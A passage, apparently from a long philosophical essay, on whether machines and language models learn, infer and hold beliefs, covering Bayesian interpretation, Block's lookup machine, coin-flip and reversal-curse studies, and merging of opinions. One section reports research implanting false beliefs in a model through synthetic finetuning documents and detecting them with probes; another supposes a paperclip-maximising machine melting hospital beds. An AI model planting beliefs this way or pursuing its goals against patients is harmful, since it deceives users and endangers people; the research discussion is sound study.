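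The counter fits other readings equally well, such as one in which the coins land heads 90 and 10 per cent of the time and each head multiplies the odds by nine. Virgo and colleagues accept this. Whether a reading is consistent is an empirical question about the machine, but we can't tell from its internal changes which of several consistent readings is correct.

The device that Anna and Tom argued about counts reds and whites, and a device that follows Laplace's rule can keep the same counts. An observer can therefore interpret either device's counts as an ordinary learner's evidence or as a record of draws from the opposite-colour urn. The 2021 theory does not distinguish the two devices because it covers only how inputs change a machine's states. To tell them apart, we have to look at what each device does with its counts, such as how it bets.

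Under this definition, even a diary that records every coin toss in order can be read as a perfect Bayesian reasoner with any prior, whether inductive, anti-inductive or neither. Each history leaves the diary in a different state, so we can choose a prior, work out the posterior after each history, and assign it to the matching state. The result is always consistent. The same method works for a non-inferring system that stores everything anyone tells it. As with the rock, the person who makes the interpretation does all the calculating. Inference therefore requires more than consistency. Something in the system must also use the stored evidence to produce a prediction, a conclusion or an action.

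### Systems that ignore their input

A machine that stays in the same state whether it receives heads or tails can't consistently be interpreted as inferring which of the two coins is in use. After heads, its probability for the heads-heavy coin should rise from 1/2 to 3/4, and after tails it should fall to 1/4. But the machine is in the same state either way, and one state can have only one set of probabilities.

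The only consistent interpretations are those in which the input gives the machine no information about the hypotheses. For example, we could say that it is certain the coin is fair, or certain that heads comes up a quarter of the time. So a system that ignores its input can be interpreted as a reasoner, but only as one with trivial beliefs. Virgo and colleagues note that every machine has a trivial interpretation of this kind, so the rock has one too. Having such an interpretation therefore doesn't distinguish a trivial-prior system that merely displays "1/2" from the rock.

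The version that calculates the chances for the monkey's urn does change state with every ball, and we can consistently read it as revising its estimate of the urn's original contents. On this reading it has beliefs that respond to evidence, although its predictions never change.

The exact theory is too strict about noise. Virgo and colleagues show that if every input gives a finite-state machine some chance, however small, of moving from any state to any other, the machine has only trivial interpretations. A real circuit with a tiny chance of every possible error would therefore have only trivial interpretations. They expect that the theory could be extended to approximate reasoning.

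Later work also covered systems that act. In 1970 Roger Conant and Ross Ashby claimed that anything that regulates a system well must be a model of it. *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents* (Virgo, Biehl and colleagues, 2025) proves a version for anything that keeps itself or its surroundings within limits chosen by an observer. The observer treats the regulator in a given state as believing that the environment is in one of the conditions that, combined with that state, will keep things within the limits. The paper proves that these beliefs change consistently, meaning that the regulator never rules out a condition that its evidence leaves open.

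The theorem covers a doorstop, whose task is to keep a door open. A doorstop has only one relevant state, so its supposed belief never changes, and Virgo and colleagues see no need to take that belief seriously. They contrast the doorstop with a detective, who rules out suspects as clues come in, and place many simple robots and animals between the two. The observer decides what to treat as the agent and what it is trying to do, but the patterns that make an interpretation possible are in the system itself.

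*A Bayesian Interpretation of the Internal Model Principle* (2025) contains a related result for controllers that can observe everything they control. *Verifying Good Regulator Conditions for Hypergraph Observers* (2026) applies the newer theorem to observers in a theoretical model of physics. Neither paper changes the conclusion about the doorstop.

### Block's lookup machine

Requiring a system to also give the right answers would rule out a diary, which answers no questions, but it would not guarantee inference. *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (Ned Block, 1981) describes a machine that would give the right answers without inferring anything.

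Block imagines a machine that holds typed conversations by looking up its replies. Only finitely many conversations can be typed in an hour, because typing speed is limited. Programmers pick out all those in which one party replies sensibly and store them on tape. When a judge types a remark, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins with it and prints the second line. After the judge's next remark, it finds a conversation that begins with all three lines and prints the fourth. Block says that this machine has "the intelligence of a toaster" and that any wit in its replies belongs to the programmers.

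He compares it to a man called Jones who plays chess against two grandmasters at once. Jones plays each grandmaster's moves against the other, so he seems to play brilliantly but needs to know almost nothing about chess. Someone who discovers the method will stop admiring his play, even though every move was good.

Two systems could therefore give the same answers to anything a judge might type, although only one of them infers. Asking what the machine *would* have said doesn't show that it doesn't infer, since it has a sensible reply stored for every remark. Chalmers's requirement of separate parts does show this, because the machine has no single place for "it is raining" where many conditionals can act on it. Each conversation that mentions rain is a separate entry on the tape, and somebody could change one entry without affecting any other.

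McDermott (2013), in *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test*, thinks Block dismisses the machine too quickly. If scientists had a program that modelled a human mind, they could in principle convert it automatically into a table that gives the same replies faster. McDermott argues that anyone who credits the original program with mental states should also credit the converted one with them. This may be right about intelligence, but it is less convincing about inference. The table may only retrieve answers that were inferred when it was built, just as someone who works out a sum on Monday can remember the answer on Tuesday without inferring it again.

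### The size of the table

Nobody could build Block's machine as he first describes it. Block considers an estimate that there are 10^30 grammatical English sentences of twenty words. If only 10^15 of them make sense, and an hour's conversation contains a hundred, there are 10^1500 possible hour-long conversations, while the observable universe contains about 10^80 atoms.

The same thing happens with modus ponens. A thousand sentences can form a million conditionals. A table listing the consequences of every set of twenty conditionals would need about 4 × 10^101 entries, whereas a program of a few lines could compute any entry on request.

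Block replies that his machine only has to be logically possible, because he is attacking a claim about what intelligence is. If being intelligent meant being able to give sensible answers, then even a physically impossible machine that gave them would be intelligent. This is a good reply to anyone who defines intelligence that way. But McDermott reports that Jack Copeland and Diane Proudfoot don't think Alan Turing did. In their view, Turing claimed only that any machine in the actual world that did well in his conversational test would be thinking, so a machine too big for the actual world is no counterexample. David Dowe and Alan Hájek proposed adding to the test a limit on the program's size, which would force the program to compress its information.

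Block anticipated such a move and regards it as a concession, because anyone who adds a condition about size, or about avoiding an explosive search, has agreed that the internal process matters. He is right, but the condition also makes behaviour much better evidence of that process. If a machine of ordinary size correctly answers a wide range of questions that nobody could have listed in advance, it can't be reading all the answers from a table and must be working out at least some of them.

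The strength of this evidence depends on the questions. Block suggests that a much smaller table could imitate an ordinary, easily distracted person if the programmers added some tricks. He mentions Joseph Weizenbaum's program from the 1960s, which imitated a psychiatrist in about two hundred lines of code by picking out words such as "father" and turning the user's remarks into questions. Weizenbaum's secretary asked him to leave the room so she could talk to it in private.

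## Whether today's language models learn and infer

Like Block's machine, a large language model, such as the ones behind ChatGPT and Claude, can hold a typed conversation, but it calculates its replies instead of looking them up. It takes the text so far, calculates a probability for every possible next token (a word or part of a word), picks one, adds it to the text and repeats. The calculation uses billions of numbers called *weights*, which developers set by training the model on a vast amount of text.

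### Fixed weights and changing predictions

A language model's weights define a prior over texts, because multiplying the model's probabilities for successive tokens gives a probability for any whole text. Developers usually leave the weights alone after release, so talking to the model doesn't change this prior. Every prior is fixed in this sense, including Laplace's rule, so fixed weights don't imply that the model never learns. Its prior would be trivial only if the earlier part of a text made no difference to its predictions for the rest.

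Language models clearly can learn and infer. If you tell one that your sister has a dog named Brillo and later ask for the dog's name, the answer "Brillo" goes from extremely improbable to almost certain. Researchers call this *in-context learning*, where the *context* is the text the model is working from.

What a model learns this way is lost when the conversation ends. The next conversation starts from the same weights and an empty context, unless software adds notes saved from earlier ones. In this respect the model resembles H.M., and the notes preserve its earlier work as the pieces on the table preserved his progress on a jigsaw.

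### Learning from coin flips

The dog's name shows that the context matters, but not that a model weighs evidence sensibly. Gupta, Corona and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian*, using small open models whose probabilities for "heads" and "tails" they could read directly. After openings such as "I flipped a coin and it landed on", every model gave heads more than half the probability. When told how often the coin landed heads, the models without extra training to follow instructions barely changed their predictions, still giving heads about 60 to 80 per cent. Showing them actual flips worked better. Three flips noticeably improved the predictions, though even a hundred didn't bring them fully to the true rate.

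The preference for heads may come from the text these models learned to predict, since people may write "heads" more often than "tails". If so, it may not be a mistake about coins.

Gupta and colleagues also showed the models 100 flips in which the chance of heads dropped from 75 to 25 per cent halfway through. The models adjusted faster than a system that counted every flip equally would, and in some cases a simple rule described their predictions almost perfectly. After each flip, the rule multiplies the counts of heads and tails by a number γ (gamma), then adds one to the count for the side that came up. If γ is 1 and both counts start at one, this is Laplace's rule.

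The best-fitting values of γ ranged from 0.31 to 0.91, depending on the model. After many flips, the latest flip makes up 1 − γ of the total count, which is 69 per cent for the lowest value and 9 per cent for the highest. If both counts start at one, three heads in a row raise the probability of another to 80 per cent under Laplace's rule, 82 per cent with γ = 0.91 and 98 per cent with γ = 0.31. Forgetting old flips therefore makes a system expect repetition *more* strongly after a run, which is the opposite of anti-induction.

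Larger models do not always predict better. *BayesBench* (Samanta, Magesh and colleagues, 2026) showed 100 coin flips to seven open models with between 3 and 70 billion weights and compared their predictions with Laplace's rule. The predictions usually moved in the right direction, but smaller models often stayed too close to one half, as if Carnap's λ were too high. Larger models often went too far towards 0 or 1, which no λ of zero or more would explain, because even λ = 0 only reproduces the observed frequency.

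The wording of the prompt may explain some of the overshooting. It asked each model to predict the next flip and offered "heads" and "tails" as answers. Someone trying to guess correctly as often as possible would always name the more likely side, even if they thought it had only a 75 per cent chance. A model's probability of *answering* "heads" can therefore differ from any estimate it has made of the coin's chance of landing heads.

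Both groups tested models from 2024 or earlier. *Invisibilization as a Source of Probability Bias in Language Models* (2026) includes much newer ones. The models were given the contents of the urns, the colour of one chip and somebody's report about another, and then stated a probability. In nine of the ten configurations, they combined the evidence correctly to within rounding. The task tests whether models can apply Bayes's rule to known urns, so it is weaker evidence of what they expect when nobody tells them how the draws work.

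### The gambler's fallacy in models

When language models err about sequences, they often expect too much repetition. Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Economics of AI*, asked models from 2023 and 2024 to forecast a series in which part of each value carries over to the next. The smaller models forecast as though more carried over than did, while the larger ones were close to correct. Larger and newer models also did better on ten questions about common errors of belief. Gemini 1.5 Pro answered all ten correctly, while the smaller Gemini 1.5 Flash answered five and the older Gemini 1.0 Pro answered two.

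*LLM Agents Display Human Biases but Exhibit Distinct Learning Patterns* (2025) describes a similar tendency in repeated choices between a safe and a risky option. The models almost always avoided the risky option right after it produced a rare large loss, and almost always chose it right after a rare large gain. A person committing the gambler's fallacy, by contrast, would think that the rare event had become less likely.

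The results are very different when models have to produce a random sequence. Foster (2026), in *Do Language Models Mix?*, told six current models to choose between two letters with equal probability, ten times in a row, and showed them their previous choices. Five of the six switched letters between consecutive choices 80 to 99 per cent of the time, whereas a fair coin switches half the time. All 48 of one model's sequences contained exactly five of each letter, compared with about 12 expected from a fair coin.

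An urn with five balls of each colour also produces exactly five of each, but consecutive draws from it differ only 56 per cent of the time. The models' choices look more like draws under the prior that gives each draw a 9/10 chance of differing from the last.

However, a model could alternate its choices because that is an easy way to give two letters equal shares, even if it would not give a low probability to a second head when predicting flips of a fair coin. When Foster offered the models a random number generator, they used it in nearly every one of these decisions and matched the stated probabilities closely. To test properly for the gambler's fallacy, a researcher would tell a model that a coin is fair, show it runs of different lengths and ask for the chance of heads on the next flip.

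### Premises in the context

A language model can draw conclusions from premises that appeared only in its training data, but it is much better at drawing them from premises in its context.

*How Do LLMs Perform Two-Hop Reasoning in Context?* (Guo, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) studies inferences such as "Socrates is human, all humans are mortal, therefore Socrates is mortal". Language models could make such inferences, but tended to guess at random when the researchers added distracting premises. To find out why, the researchers trained a very small model on invented examples. It also guessed among the possible answers for a long time, and then its accuracy jumped to 100 per cent. They examined its workings and identified how it had learned to ignore the distracting premises. Like the mechanical calculator in Devitt and Roberts, the small model embodied a rule that nobody had stated to it.

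Some systems built around language models have constructed much longer chains of inference. In 2024 Google DeepMind's AlphaProof, which combines a language model with learning by trial and error, solved three of the six problems from that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school pupils. It wrote its solutions in a formal language, and a program called a proof checker verified that each step followed from earlier ones by fixed rules. The checker would have rejected a solution that only sounded right.

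People translated the problems into the formal language by hand for AlphaProof, and the checker showed it which of its steps failed. But nobody gave it the solutions to copy, and being told that a step is wrong doesn't supply the right one. Random guesses would almost never pass the checker, so even if AlphaProof only guesses and the checker does all the inferring, the quality of its guesses still needs explaining. It is no longer plausible that systems built from language models can't chain inferences together.

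### Premises in the weights

In 2023 Lukas Berglund and colleagues described a failure they called the *reversal curse*. A model trained on the sentence "Olga Brandt is the mayor of Tilby" may learn to answer "Who is Olga Brandt?" but still be unable to answer "Who is the mayor of Tilby?", although the sentence answers both questions.

*A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) explains this partly by the direction of training. Most language models learn to predict each token from those before it. The sentence about Tilby therefore teaches a model to continue from "Olga Brandt" to "the mayor of Tilby", but gives it no direct practice in the reverse direction. *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge* (2026) proves for a simplified model that training in one direction leaves the weights that would store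 the other direction at zero.

The reversal curse matters less in ordinary text than the experiments suggest, because writers repeat themselves. If an article mentions Olga Brandt, then the mayor of Tilby, then Olga Brandt again, left-to-right training covers both directions, from name to office and from office to name. *RECALL* (2025) reports that such repeated patterns arise naturally in training text and can let models overcome the curse.

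Researchers can also reduce the problem by training models to fill in missing words anywhere in a sentence. Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026) studied why this works in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization* and found that the models succeeded only if training had made them predict the name they later needed to recall. Even then, the models seemed to store each direction of a fact as a separate entry. This is like adding "the mayor of Tilby is Olga Brandt" to the non-inferring system's memory, which would let it answer the question without inferring anything.

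The same model can often make the inference if the sentence is in its context. *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning* (2025) compares putting facts in a model's context with finetuning the model on them. (*Finetuning* is further training after a model's main training.) Models reversed facts better when the facts were in context, although the advantage was smaller with nonsense words. The advantage was large for syllogisms. Finetuning did raise performance on syllogisms above chance, but perhaps only through association. "All X include Z" is a natural continuation of "All X include Y" and "All Y include Z", and it happens to be valid. The same pattern with "some" in place of "all" is not valid.

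Models have a related difficulty combining two stored facts. A model may correctly answer which town a singer was born in and who is mayor of that town, but fail to answer who is mayor of the singer's birthplace. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) reviews the evidence, including studies in which the model retrieved the linking fact internally but often failed to use it later in its calculation. If the model first writes down the town's name, it can use that name from its context to find the mayor.

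Cherniak's standard for human believers is more lenient about beliefs that a person doesn't have in mind together. A fact stored only in a model's weights is somewhat like a belief that a person doesn't have in mind. On that comparison, a model that can't name the mayor of Tilby has made the less serious kind of mistake.

### Implanted facts

Facts from training can nevertheless affect a model's answers on subjects that seem remote from them. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) implanted 24 false claims, mostly one at a time, in an open model with 70 billion weights. One claim was that people normally bake cakes at 450°F, when the usual temperature is about 350°F. For each claim, a language model wrote 40,000 documents, such as news articles and textbooks, from a world in which the claim was true. The researchers then finetuned the target model on these documents,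 mixed with the same number of ordinary web pages.

The researchers tested whether the implanted claim affected the cake model's work on related tasks. They asked it to write software for a smart oven, to describe safety rules for commercial bakeries, and to estimate what a bakery spends on maintaining its equipment, which depends on how hot the ovens get. The models' answers usually fitted the implanted claims, except for the most absurd ones. A model trained on a false law of gravity even changed its estimate of how likely astronomers are to find planets around other stars.

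These results are weaker evidence of inference than they first appear. The researchers wrote a detailed description of each false world, including some of the claim's implications, and the documents followed that description. The model may therefore have read some of the consequences instead of inferring them. Varied documents spread a claim much better than paraphrases of a single description, but this fits either explanation, because varied documents would also mention more consequences. It seems unlikely that many of the documents discussed the maintenance budgets of bakeries, but it would be better to check which of the tested consequences appear in them than to assume this.

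Slocum and colleagues also tested whether the models would keep the implanted claims when challenged. In one test, they told each model that it had just been trained on something false and should answer from first principles. In another, a second model argued against the claim for four rounds. The models kept most of the implanted claims and often argued back. Models that were only instructed in a prompt to accept a claim gave similar answers at first but often abandoned it when challenged.

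Models were less consistent about the most absurd claims. The model trained on the false law of gravity used it to solve physics problems, but when asked to criticise a text that stated the law, it correctly said the law was false. Dennett might say of this model, as he does of people who deceive themselves, that there is no fact about which law it believes.

The researchers also tested the models with *probes*, simple classifiers that use a model's internal activity to predict whether it is processing a true or a false statement. Ordinary probes classified most of the implanted claims as true. Probes designed to separate implanted falsehoods from genuine knowledge identified most of the falsehoods but missed the most plausible ones. Slocum and colleagues warn that identifying a claim as implanted doesn't show that the model disbelieves it. The false documents contained more words expressing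 surprise than ordinary web pages do, and the probes may have picked up on that.

### Two strategies against minds in language models

The argument that minds require rational beliefs would exclude language models only if its fourth premise were true of them, meaning that they mostly failed to move rationally from one belief to another. In *Deflating Deflationism*, Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues (2025) examine a way of defending such a premise, which they call the *robustness strategy*. They compare it to a student who does well on one tutor's arithmetic tests but no better than chance on anyone else's. The first tutor would then suspect that the student had memorised the answers. Similarly, if a model solves a problem but fails on a reworded version, we have less reason to think that it understands the problem.

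Grzankowski and colleagues accept that failures can count as evidence, but think failures often have other explanations. For example, many models have miscounted the letter "r" in "strawberry" because they received the word as a few tokens and not as separate letters, which is more a problem with perception than with arithmetic. People also make mistakes that seem to come from matching a question to a familiar answer. When asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark, many say two, though the Ark was Noah's. Critics also have to say how much of the human pattern of success a system must show to have an ability, and theories of belief differ on this.

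The reversal curse is a better example for the critics than "strawberry", because nothing prevents the model from reading the question. If a model can't say who the mayor of Tilby is, a follower of Davidson's holism could doubt that it really believes Olga Brandt is the mayor. But the model can usually make the inference when the sentence is in its prompt. The curse is therefore a reason not to call everything in a model's weights a belief, but a much weaker reason to deny that the model has any beliefs.

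Other critics argue from how a model was made or how it works, an approach Grzankowski and colleagues call the *etiological strategy*. These critics can grant that a model's answers are perfectly rational, but they deny that good answers are enough to show belief. They therefore reject Dennett's view that a system has beliefs if we can reliably predict its behavior by attributing beliefs to it.

One version holds that we don't need beliefs to explain a model's output because the model is only predicting the next token. Grzankowski and colleagues reply that an explanation in terms of prediction need not compete with one in terms of beliefs. Neuroscientists can explain a person's movements without mentioning beliefs, but few people conclude that the person has none. Predicting the next word after "All men are mortal, Socrates is a man, therefore Socrates is" is also a problem in logic. Next-token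 prediction would explain any output equally well, so citing it doesn't help us predict what the model can do.

They concede that the strategy works better against claims about experience. A model trained on many human descriptions of pain would produce similar descriptions whether or not it felt any, so its reports give little reason to think it feels pain.

### Bender and Koller's octopus

Another version of the etiological strategy holds that a model's training lacks something that understanding requires. Emily Bender and Alexander Koller defended it in *Climbing towards NLU* (2020) with a story about two people stranded on separate islands, who send each other messages through an undersea cable. A very clever octopus taps the cable. It has never seen the islands, but it learns which messages tend to follow which, and eventually cuts the cable and answers in one person's place. Its small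 talk convinces the other islander, who later writes that a bear is attacking and asks how to make a weapon out of sticks. The octopus doesn't know what bears or sticks are, so it can't give useful advice.

Bender and Koller concluded that no system can learn meaning from the form of language alone, because meaning connects words with something outside language. They dispute the premise that sensible text shows that its producer has states that are about something. In 2021 Bender and three co-authors added that a model's training data never includes sharing thoughts with a listener.

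Grzankowski and colleagues answer that a model may learn to represent what writers think because this helps it predict what they will write. Developers also train models on people's ratings of their replies, which further rewards the models for tracking what a reader wants. The premise about form has also become less true of actual systems since 2020, because developers now train many models on images and on the results of running code the models write. The original argument would still apply to a model trained only on text. But if such a model gave good advice about bears and sticks it had never read about, Bender and Koller would need a new explanation.

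### The case for beliefs and desires

Grzankowski and colleagues defend what they call *modest inflationism*. On an undemanding theory, a belief is an internal state that has a content and functions as beliefs usually do, for example by combining with desires to cause actions. They argue that if a language model has such states, we may say it has beliefs in that sense, even if human beliefs involve more. They are much more cautious about attributing consciousness to language models.

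Chalmers's subscripts can separate belief₁, the undemanding state, from belief₂, whatever humans have. A critic can then accept that models have belief₁ and deny that they have belief₂. Grzankowski and colleagues want to add that belief₁ is a mental state. Unless the critic disagrees with them about what models do, feel or deserve, this further dispute seems to be only about the word "mental".

Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever go further in *Going Whole Hog* (2025), though they take no position on consciousness. They start from ordinary observations, for example that a model answers questions and makes suggestions. They then argue that answering a question requires knowledge, knowledge requires belief, and acting requires intention. They reject the etiological premise, that a system can't think if it is "just" predicting tokens. They also reject the robustness premise, that serious errors rule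 out a mind, because people make serious errors too.

The first observation is the weak point, because we would ordinarily say that Block's lookup machine answers questions too, and by the same reasoning it would have knowledge and beliefs. Cappelen and Dever could accept this result. If they don't, they need to explain how a language model differs from the machine, and the obvious way is to look at how each produces its answers.

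In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024), Simon Goldstein and Benjamin Levinstein use evidence about the internal workings of language models to argue that they meet the main philosophical theories' conditions for representation, a claim that Bender and Koller dispute. Some of the best evidence comes from an experiment that Kenneth Li and colleagues published in 2022. They trained a small model on lists of moves in the board game Othello, without giving it the rules or a board. They could read the state of the board from the model's internal activity, and when they altered that activity, the model's predictions changed to match the altered board.

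Besides representation, Goldstein and Levinstein require that beliefs and desires together explain action. They found inconclusive evidence that models have stable dispositions to act, so they left open whether ChatGPT has desires. If a belief is a state that guides action towards what one wants, ChatGPT cannot have beliefs without desires. They were writing about chatbots that mostly produced text on request. Agents that spend days on a proof or a program give observers far more behaviour to explain, though it is a separate question whether stable goals explain it best.

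## Whether any argument could persuade every mind

The models that Slocum and colleagues trained on false claims still held most of those claims after four rounds of argument. In *No Universally Compelling Arguments*, Yudkowsky makes the much more general claim that for any argument, however good, some possible mind would not accept it. He gives two reasons.

### Counting minds

One reason to doubt that any argument could persuade every mind is the number of possible minds. Yudkowsky considers every mind that a trillion bits could fully describe, which would fit on a 125-gigabyte drive. Those bits can be set in two to the trillionth power ways, a number with about 300 billion digits. A claim about all of these minds has that many chances to be false, and a claim that something is true of at least one of them has that many chances to be true.

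But this is the number of descriptions, and most of them don't describe minds. In *The Universe of Minds*, Yampolskiy (2014) treats minds as programs and programs as whole numbers, but notes that not every number encodes a mind. The number of minds depends on what we mean by "mind".

Even a huge number of minds could all respond to an argument in the same way. Yampolskiy shows that there are infinitely many minds by taking one whose favourite number is N, making a copy whose favourite number is N+1, and so on. If the original accepts a proof in arithmetic, all the copies presumably accept it too. And if a claim follows from a definition, it holds in every case, however many there are, just as none of the infinitely many triangles has four sides.

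Yudkowsky partly allows for this in an earlier post, *The Design Space of Minds-in-General*, which claims only that for almost any *logically consistent* property we can imagine, some possible mind has it. If drawing conclusions is part of what "mind" means, a mind that never draws any is a contradiction. He complains in the post about people who say that whatever doesn't work their way is "by definition" not a mind, but counting possible minds can't show whether their definition is a bad one. A later version, Arbital's *Mind design space is wide*, is more cautious and holds only that a claim about all possible AIs is much more dubious than a claim about at least one.

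### The little gray man

Yudkowsky's other reason doesn't depend on counting. Suppose a machine accepts an argument when one of its transistors outputs +3 volts at a certain moment. We could build a near-copy with a trapdoor under that transistor. At that moment, a little gray man climbs out and sets the output to −3 volts, so the near-copy doesn't accept the argument. If an argument could persuade every possible machine, Yudkowsky writes, a little blue woman would have to appear from nowhere and stop him.

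The near-copy is a better example than the three test systems because it learns and infers normally about everything else. A definition of "mind" that excluded it would also exclude people with one belief that nothing can change.

However, changing one transistor may not be enough. If its output affects only what the machine prints, we could say that the machine accepted the argument and reported the opposite, like the predictor with an inverter attached to its display. The −3 volts must also affect the machine's later reasoning and plans. The gray man will also have to intervene again, because a machine that still accepts the premises may later reach the same conclusion through different reasoning.

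A builder could probably make a machine reject every argument for one conclusion, such as a particular age for the earth, and leave the rest of the machine working well. To make it reject modus ponens everywhere, the builder would have to interfere with nearly every inference it makes. The machine would then be close to the system that cannot infer, and people could again doubt that it was a mind. So Yudkowsky's argument works for particular conclusions on almost any definition of "mind", but it requires a broad definition to work for the most basic rules of reasoning.

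### Every system or every sane system

A participant in the discussion of *No Universally Compelling Arguments in Math or Science* thought people were using "universally compelling" in two senses. In the first, an argument must persuade every physical system, even a rock, and no argument in any subject does that. In the second, it must persuade every sufficiently sane and intelligent mind, which the participant thought the arguments for relativity and quantum mechanics would do, at least eventually.

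Somebody objected that this is circular. If being sane means using modus ponens and having an inductive prior, then we have defined sane minds as the ones our arguments work on, so it is no surprise that our arguments persuade all of them.

Another participant replied by defining a sufficiently sane and intelligent mind as one with a strong enough tendency to draw true conclusions from a wide enough variety of evidence. This definition doesn't mention any rule of reasoning. We expect such a mind to use modus ponens, but only because we think modus ponens leads to true conclusions. In the same way, we can define a good sprinter as someone who runs 100 metres quickly, and then discover that good sprinters have strong legs.

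This answers the charge of circularity, but we still have to use our own reasoning to decide which conclusions are true. The problem is less serious for predictions. If two systems disagree about when the next eclipse will happen, they can wait and observe when it happens.

But a tendency allows exceptions. The machine with the gray man draws true conclusions from nearly all its evidence, so it is sane by this definition, yet it rejects the argument. If we allow no exceptions, every sane mind will accept every sound argument, but only because we have defined "sane" that way.

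Defining sanity by practical success has a similar problem, because a mind can do well in the world partly by refusing to accept certain arguments. One participant cited Upton Sinclair's remark that people struggle to understand something when their jobs depend on not understanding it.

It is therefore hard to say anything both true and interesting about how all sane minds would respond to a single argument. Mathematicians have had more success describing how opinions change as evidence accumulates.

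### Merging of opinions

In 1962 David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved a theorem about two observers who start with different priors, watch the same endless series of events and update correctly. If one observer knows the process that produces the events, and the other's prior does not rule out anything that process can produce, their disagreement will shrink to zero with probability one. Disagreement here means the largest difference between the probabilities the two observers give to any future event.

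"Rule out" here means giving a probability of zero. The condition covers infinite sequences as well as single events. For example, a prior might allow any particular run of heads but still give zero probability to heads coming up three quarters of the time in the long run.

The proof in QuantEcon's online lecture *Merging of Opinions* uses a running ratio. This is the probability that the true process gave to everything seen so far, divided by the probability that the prior gave to it. Each new event multiplies the ratio by the event's true probability divided by its predicted probability. If the prior meets the condition, the ratio settles at some positive number, so the multipliers must approach one. This means that the predictions approach the true probabilities. The full proof extends this result from predictions of the next event to predictions of the whole future.

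Parmigiani (2012) sums up the result in *The Contributions of David Blackwell to Bayesian Decision Theory*, saying that all rational "(and not too opinionated)" agents will agree given enough common data. The trivial prior and the opposite-colour urn prior are too opinionated, as the example of a biased coin shows.

### A coin that lands heads three quarters of the time

The share of heads from this coin will approach 75 per cent with probability one. The trivial prior for a fair coin assigns probability one to the share approaching 50 per cent, so it assigns probability zero to the share approaching 75 per cent.

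The opposite-colour urn rules it out too. Freedman proved in *Bernard Friedman's Urn* (1965) that the share of each colour in urns of this family is bound to approach one half. If we count heads as red, the system's probability for heads will approach 25 per cent, which is further from the truth than the probability given by the system that never learns, even though this system learns from every flip.

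A prior can violate the condition without looking anti-inductive. *Friedman vs Pólya* (2025) examines urns in which each draw is sometimes followed by adding balls of the opposite colour, and otherwise by adding only balls of the colour drawn. The share of each colour approaches one half, however rare the opposite-colour additions are. A system that expected such an urn could make almost the same predictions as Laplace's rule for a long time, even though it had ruled out the biased coin from the start.

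Laplace's rule doesn't strictly meet the condition either. It spreads probability evenly over all possible chances of heads, and since there are infinitely many, each exact value gets probability zero.

| Prior | Eventual probability of heads | Probability given beforehand to a long-run share of exactly 75% | Probability given beforehand to a share between 74% and 76% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laplace's rule | 75% | 0 | 2% |
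| Fair independent flips | 50% | 0 | 0 |
| Opposite-colour urn | 25% | 0 | 0 |

As a result, a system that follows Laplace's rule never fully agrees with someone who knows the coin's bias. The person always assigns probability one to the share of heads approaching exactly 75 per cent, and the system always assigns it zero. But their predictions for the next flip converge, which is what matters for most purposes. *Compatible Measures and Merging* (1996) defines a weaker kind of merging, which covers only the near future, and shows that it can occur even when Blackwell and Dubins's condition fails. A prior that is suitably spread around the truth is enough. Laplace's rule gives some probability to every small range around 75 per cent, while the other two priors give none.

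Two learners can also come to agree from very different starting points. In a simulation by QuantEcon, one initially gave heads a probability of 11 per cent and the other 89 per cent. After 600 flips of a coin that landed heads 65 per cent of the time on average, their probabilities for the next flip were about one percentage point apart.

### Whether reason requires an open mind

We could define a sane mind as one whose prior meets the condition, but philosophers disagree about whether rationality requires this. Nielsen and Stewart argue in *Persistent Disagreement and Polarization in a Bayesian Setting* that it does not. They ask which other prior a rational person's prior would have to be compatible with. When there are enough possibilities, no prior leaves open everything that every other prior allows, so no mind could learn from every possible source, whatever its prior.

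Nielsen and Stewart also discuss the philosopher John Earman's suggestion that scientists may belong to the same community partly because they rule out the same things. They reply that if "scientific community" is defined this way, nobody can use the members' agreement as evidence that real scientists meet the condition. This repeats the charge of circularity, but the theorem itself isn't circular. Its condition concerns what people leave open before they see the evidence, and a proof is needed to show that they will agree afterwards.

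The theorem also puts no limit on how long agreement takes, and evidence can drive reasonable people apart before it brings them together. In an example from Nielsen and Stewart, a sealed envelope contains the word "heads" or "tails". You think there is a 10 per cent chance that it contains "heads", and I think there is a 90 per cent chance. Before somebody flips a fair coin, we both think there is a 50 per cent chance that it will match the envelope. The coin lands heads. You now think a match is 10 per cent likely and I think it is 90 per cent likely, though we saw the same flip and neither of us made a mistake. We will agree again once somebody opens the envelope.

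### What shared evidence leaves open

People can come to make identical predictions and still disagree about why the events happen. Suppose somebody flips a coin out of sight, and every report you hear is "heads". The coin may have two heads, or it may be fair and the reporter may mention only the heads. If you start by thinking the two-headed coin is twice as likely as the selective reporter, you always will, because both lead to the same reports. Someone who starts with the opposite odds will keep those too, though you will both confidently predict that the next report will be "heads".

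The theorem doesn't cover mathematical proofs either, because it assumes that both observers reason perfectly and so have no use for a proof. For the same reason, it can't be applied to the system that doesn't infer. Constructivist mathematicians reject some standard proofs because they don't accept that every statement is either true or false, but they can still agree with other mathematicians about which conclusions follow from which rules.

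The most important omission is goals. Suppose a nurse and a machine that wants only paperclips both know that melting down a hospital's beds would produce millions of paperclips and leave 200 patients without a bed. The nurse leaves the beds alone and the machine melts them. Neither has made a false prediction, and neither need be surprised by anything that happens afterwards. Observations change how likely a system thinks an outcome is, but they don't change how much it wants that outcome.

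One participant in *No Universally Compelling Arguments in Math or Science* asked why we should expect all rational agents to share one prior but let each have its own goals. The theorem partly answers this. Rational agents don't need to share a prior, because evidence can lead agents with many different priors to agree. No similar theorem shows that evidence makes their goals converge. If we count only learners as minds, we can therefore expect much more agreement about facts, but we have no new reason to expect agreement about values.

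Someone who thinks there are moral facts might object that the paperclip machine has missed some of them, and so isn't sane. A participant answered that the machine, which they called Clippy, "knows what is moral and what isn't" and doesn't care. Some philosophers deny that this is possible, because they think nobody can sincerely judge an act to be wrong without being at least slightly moved to avoid it. They could say that Clippy knows only what people *call* wrong, but Clippy would melt the beds under either description.

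### The orthogonality thesis

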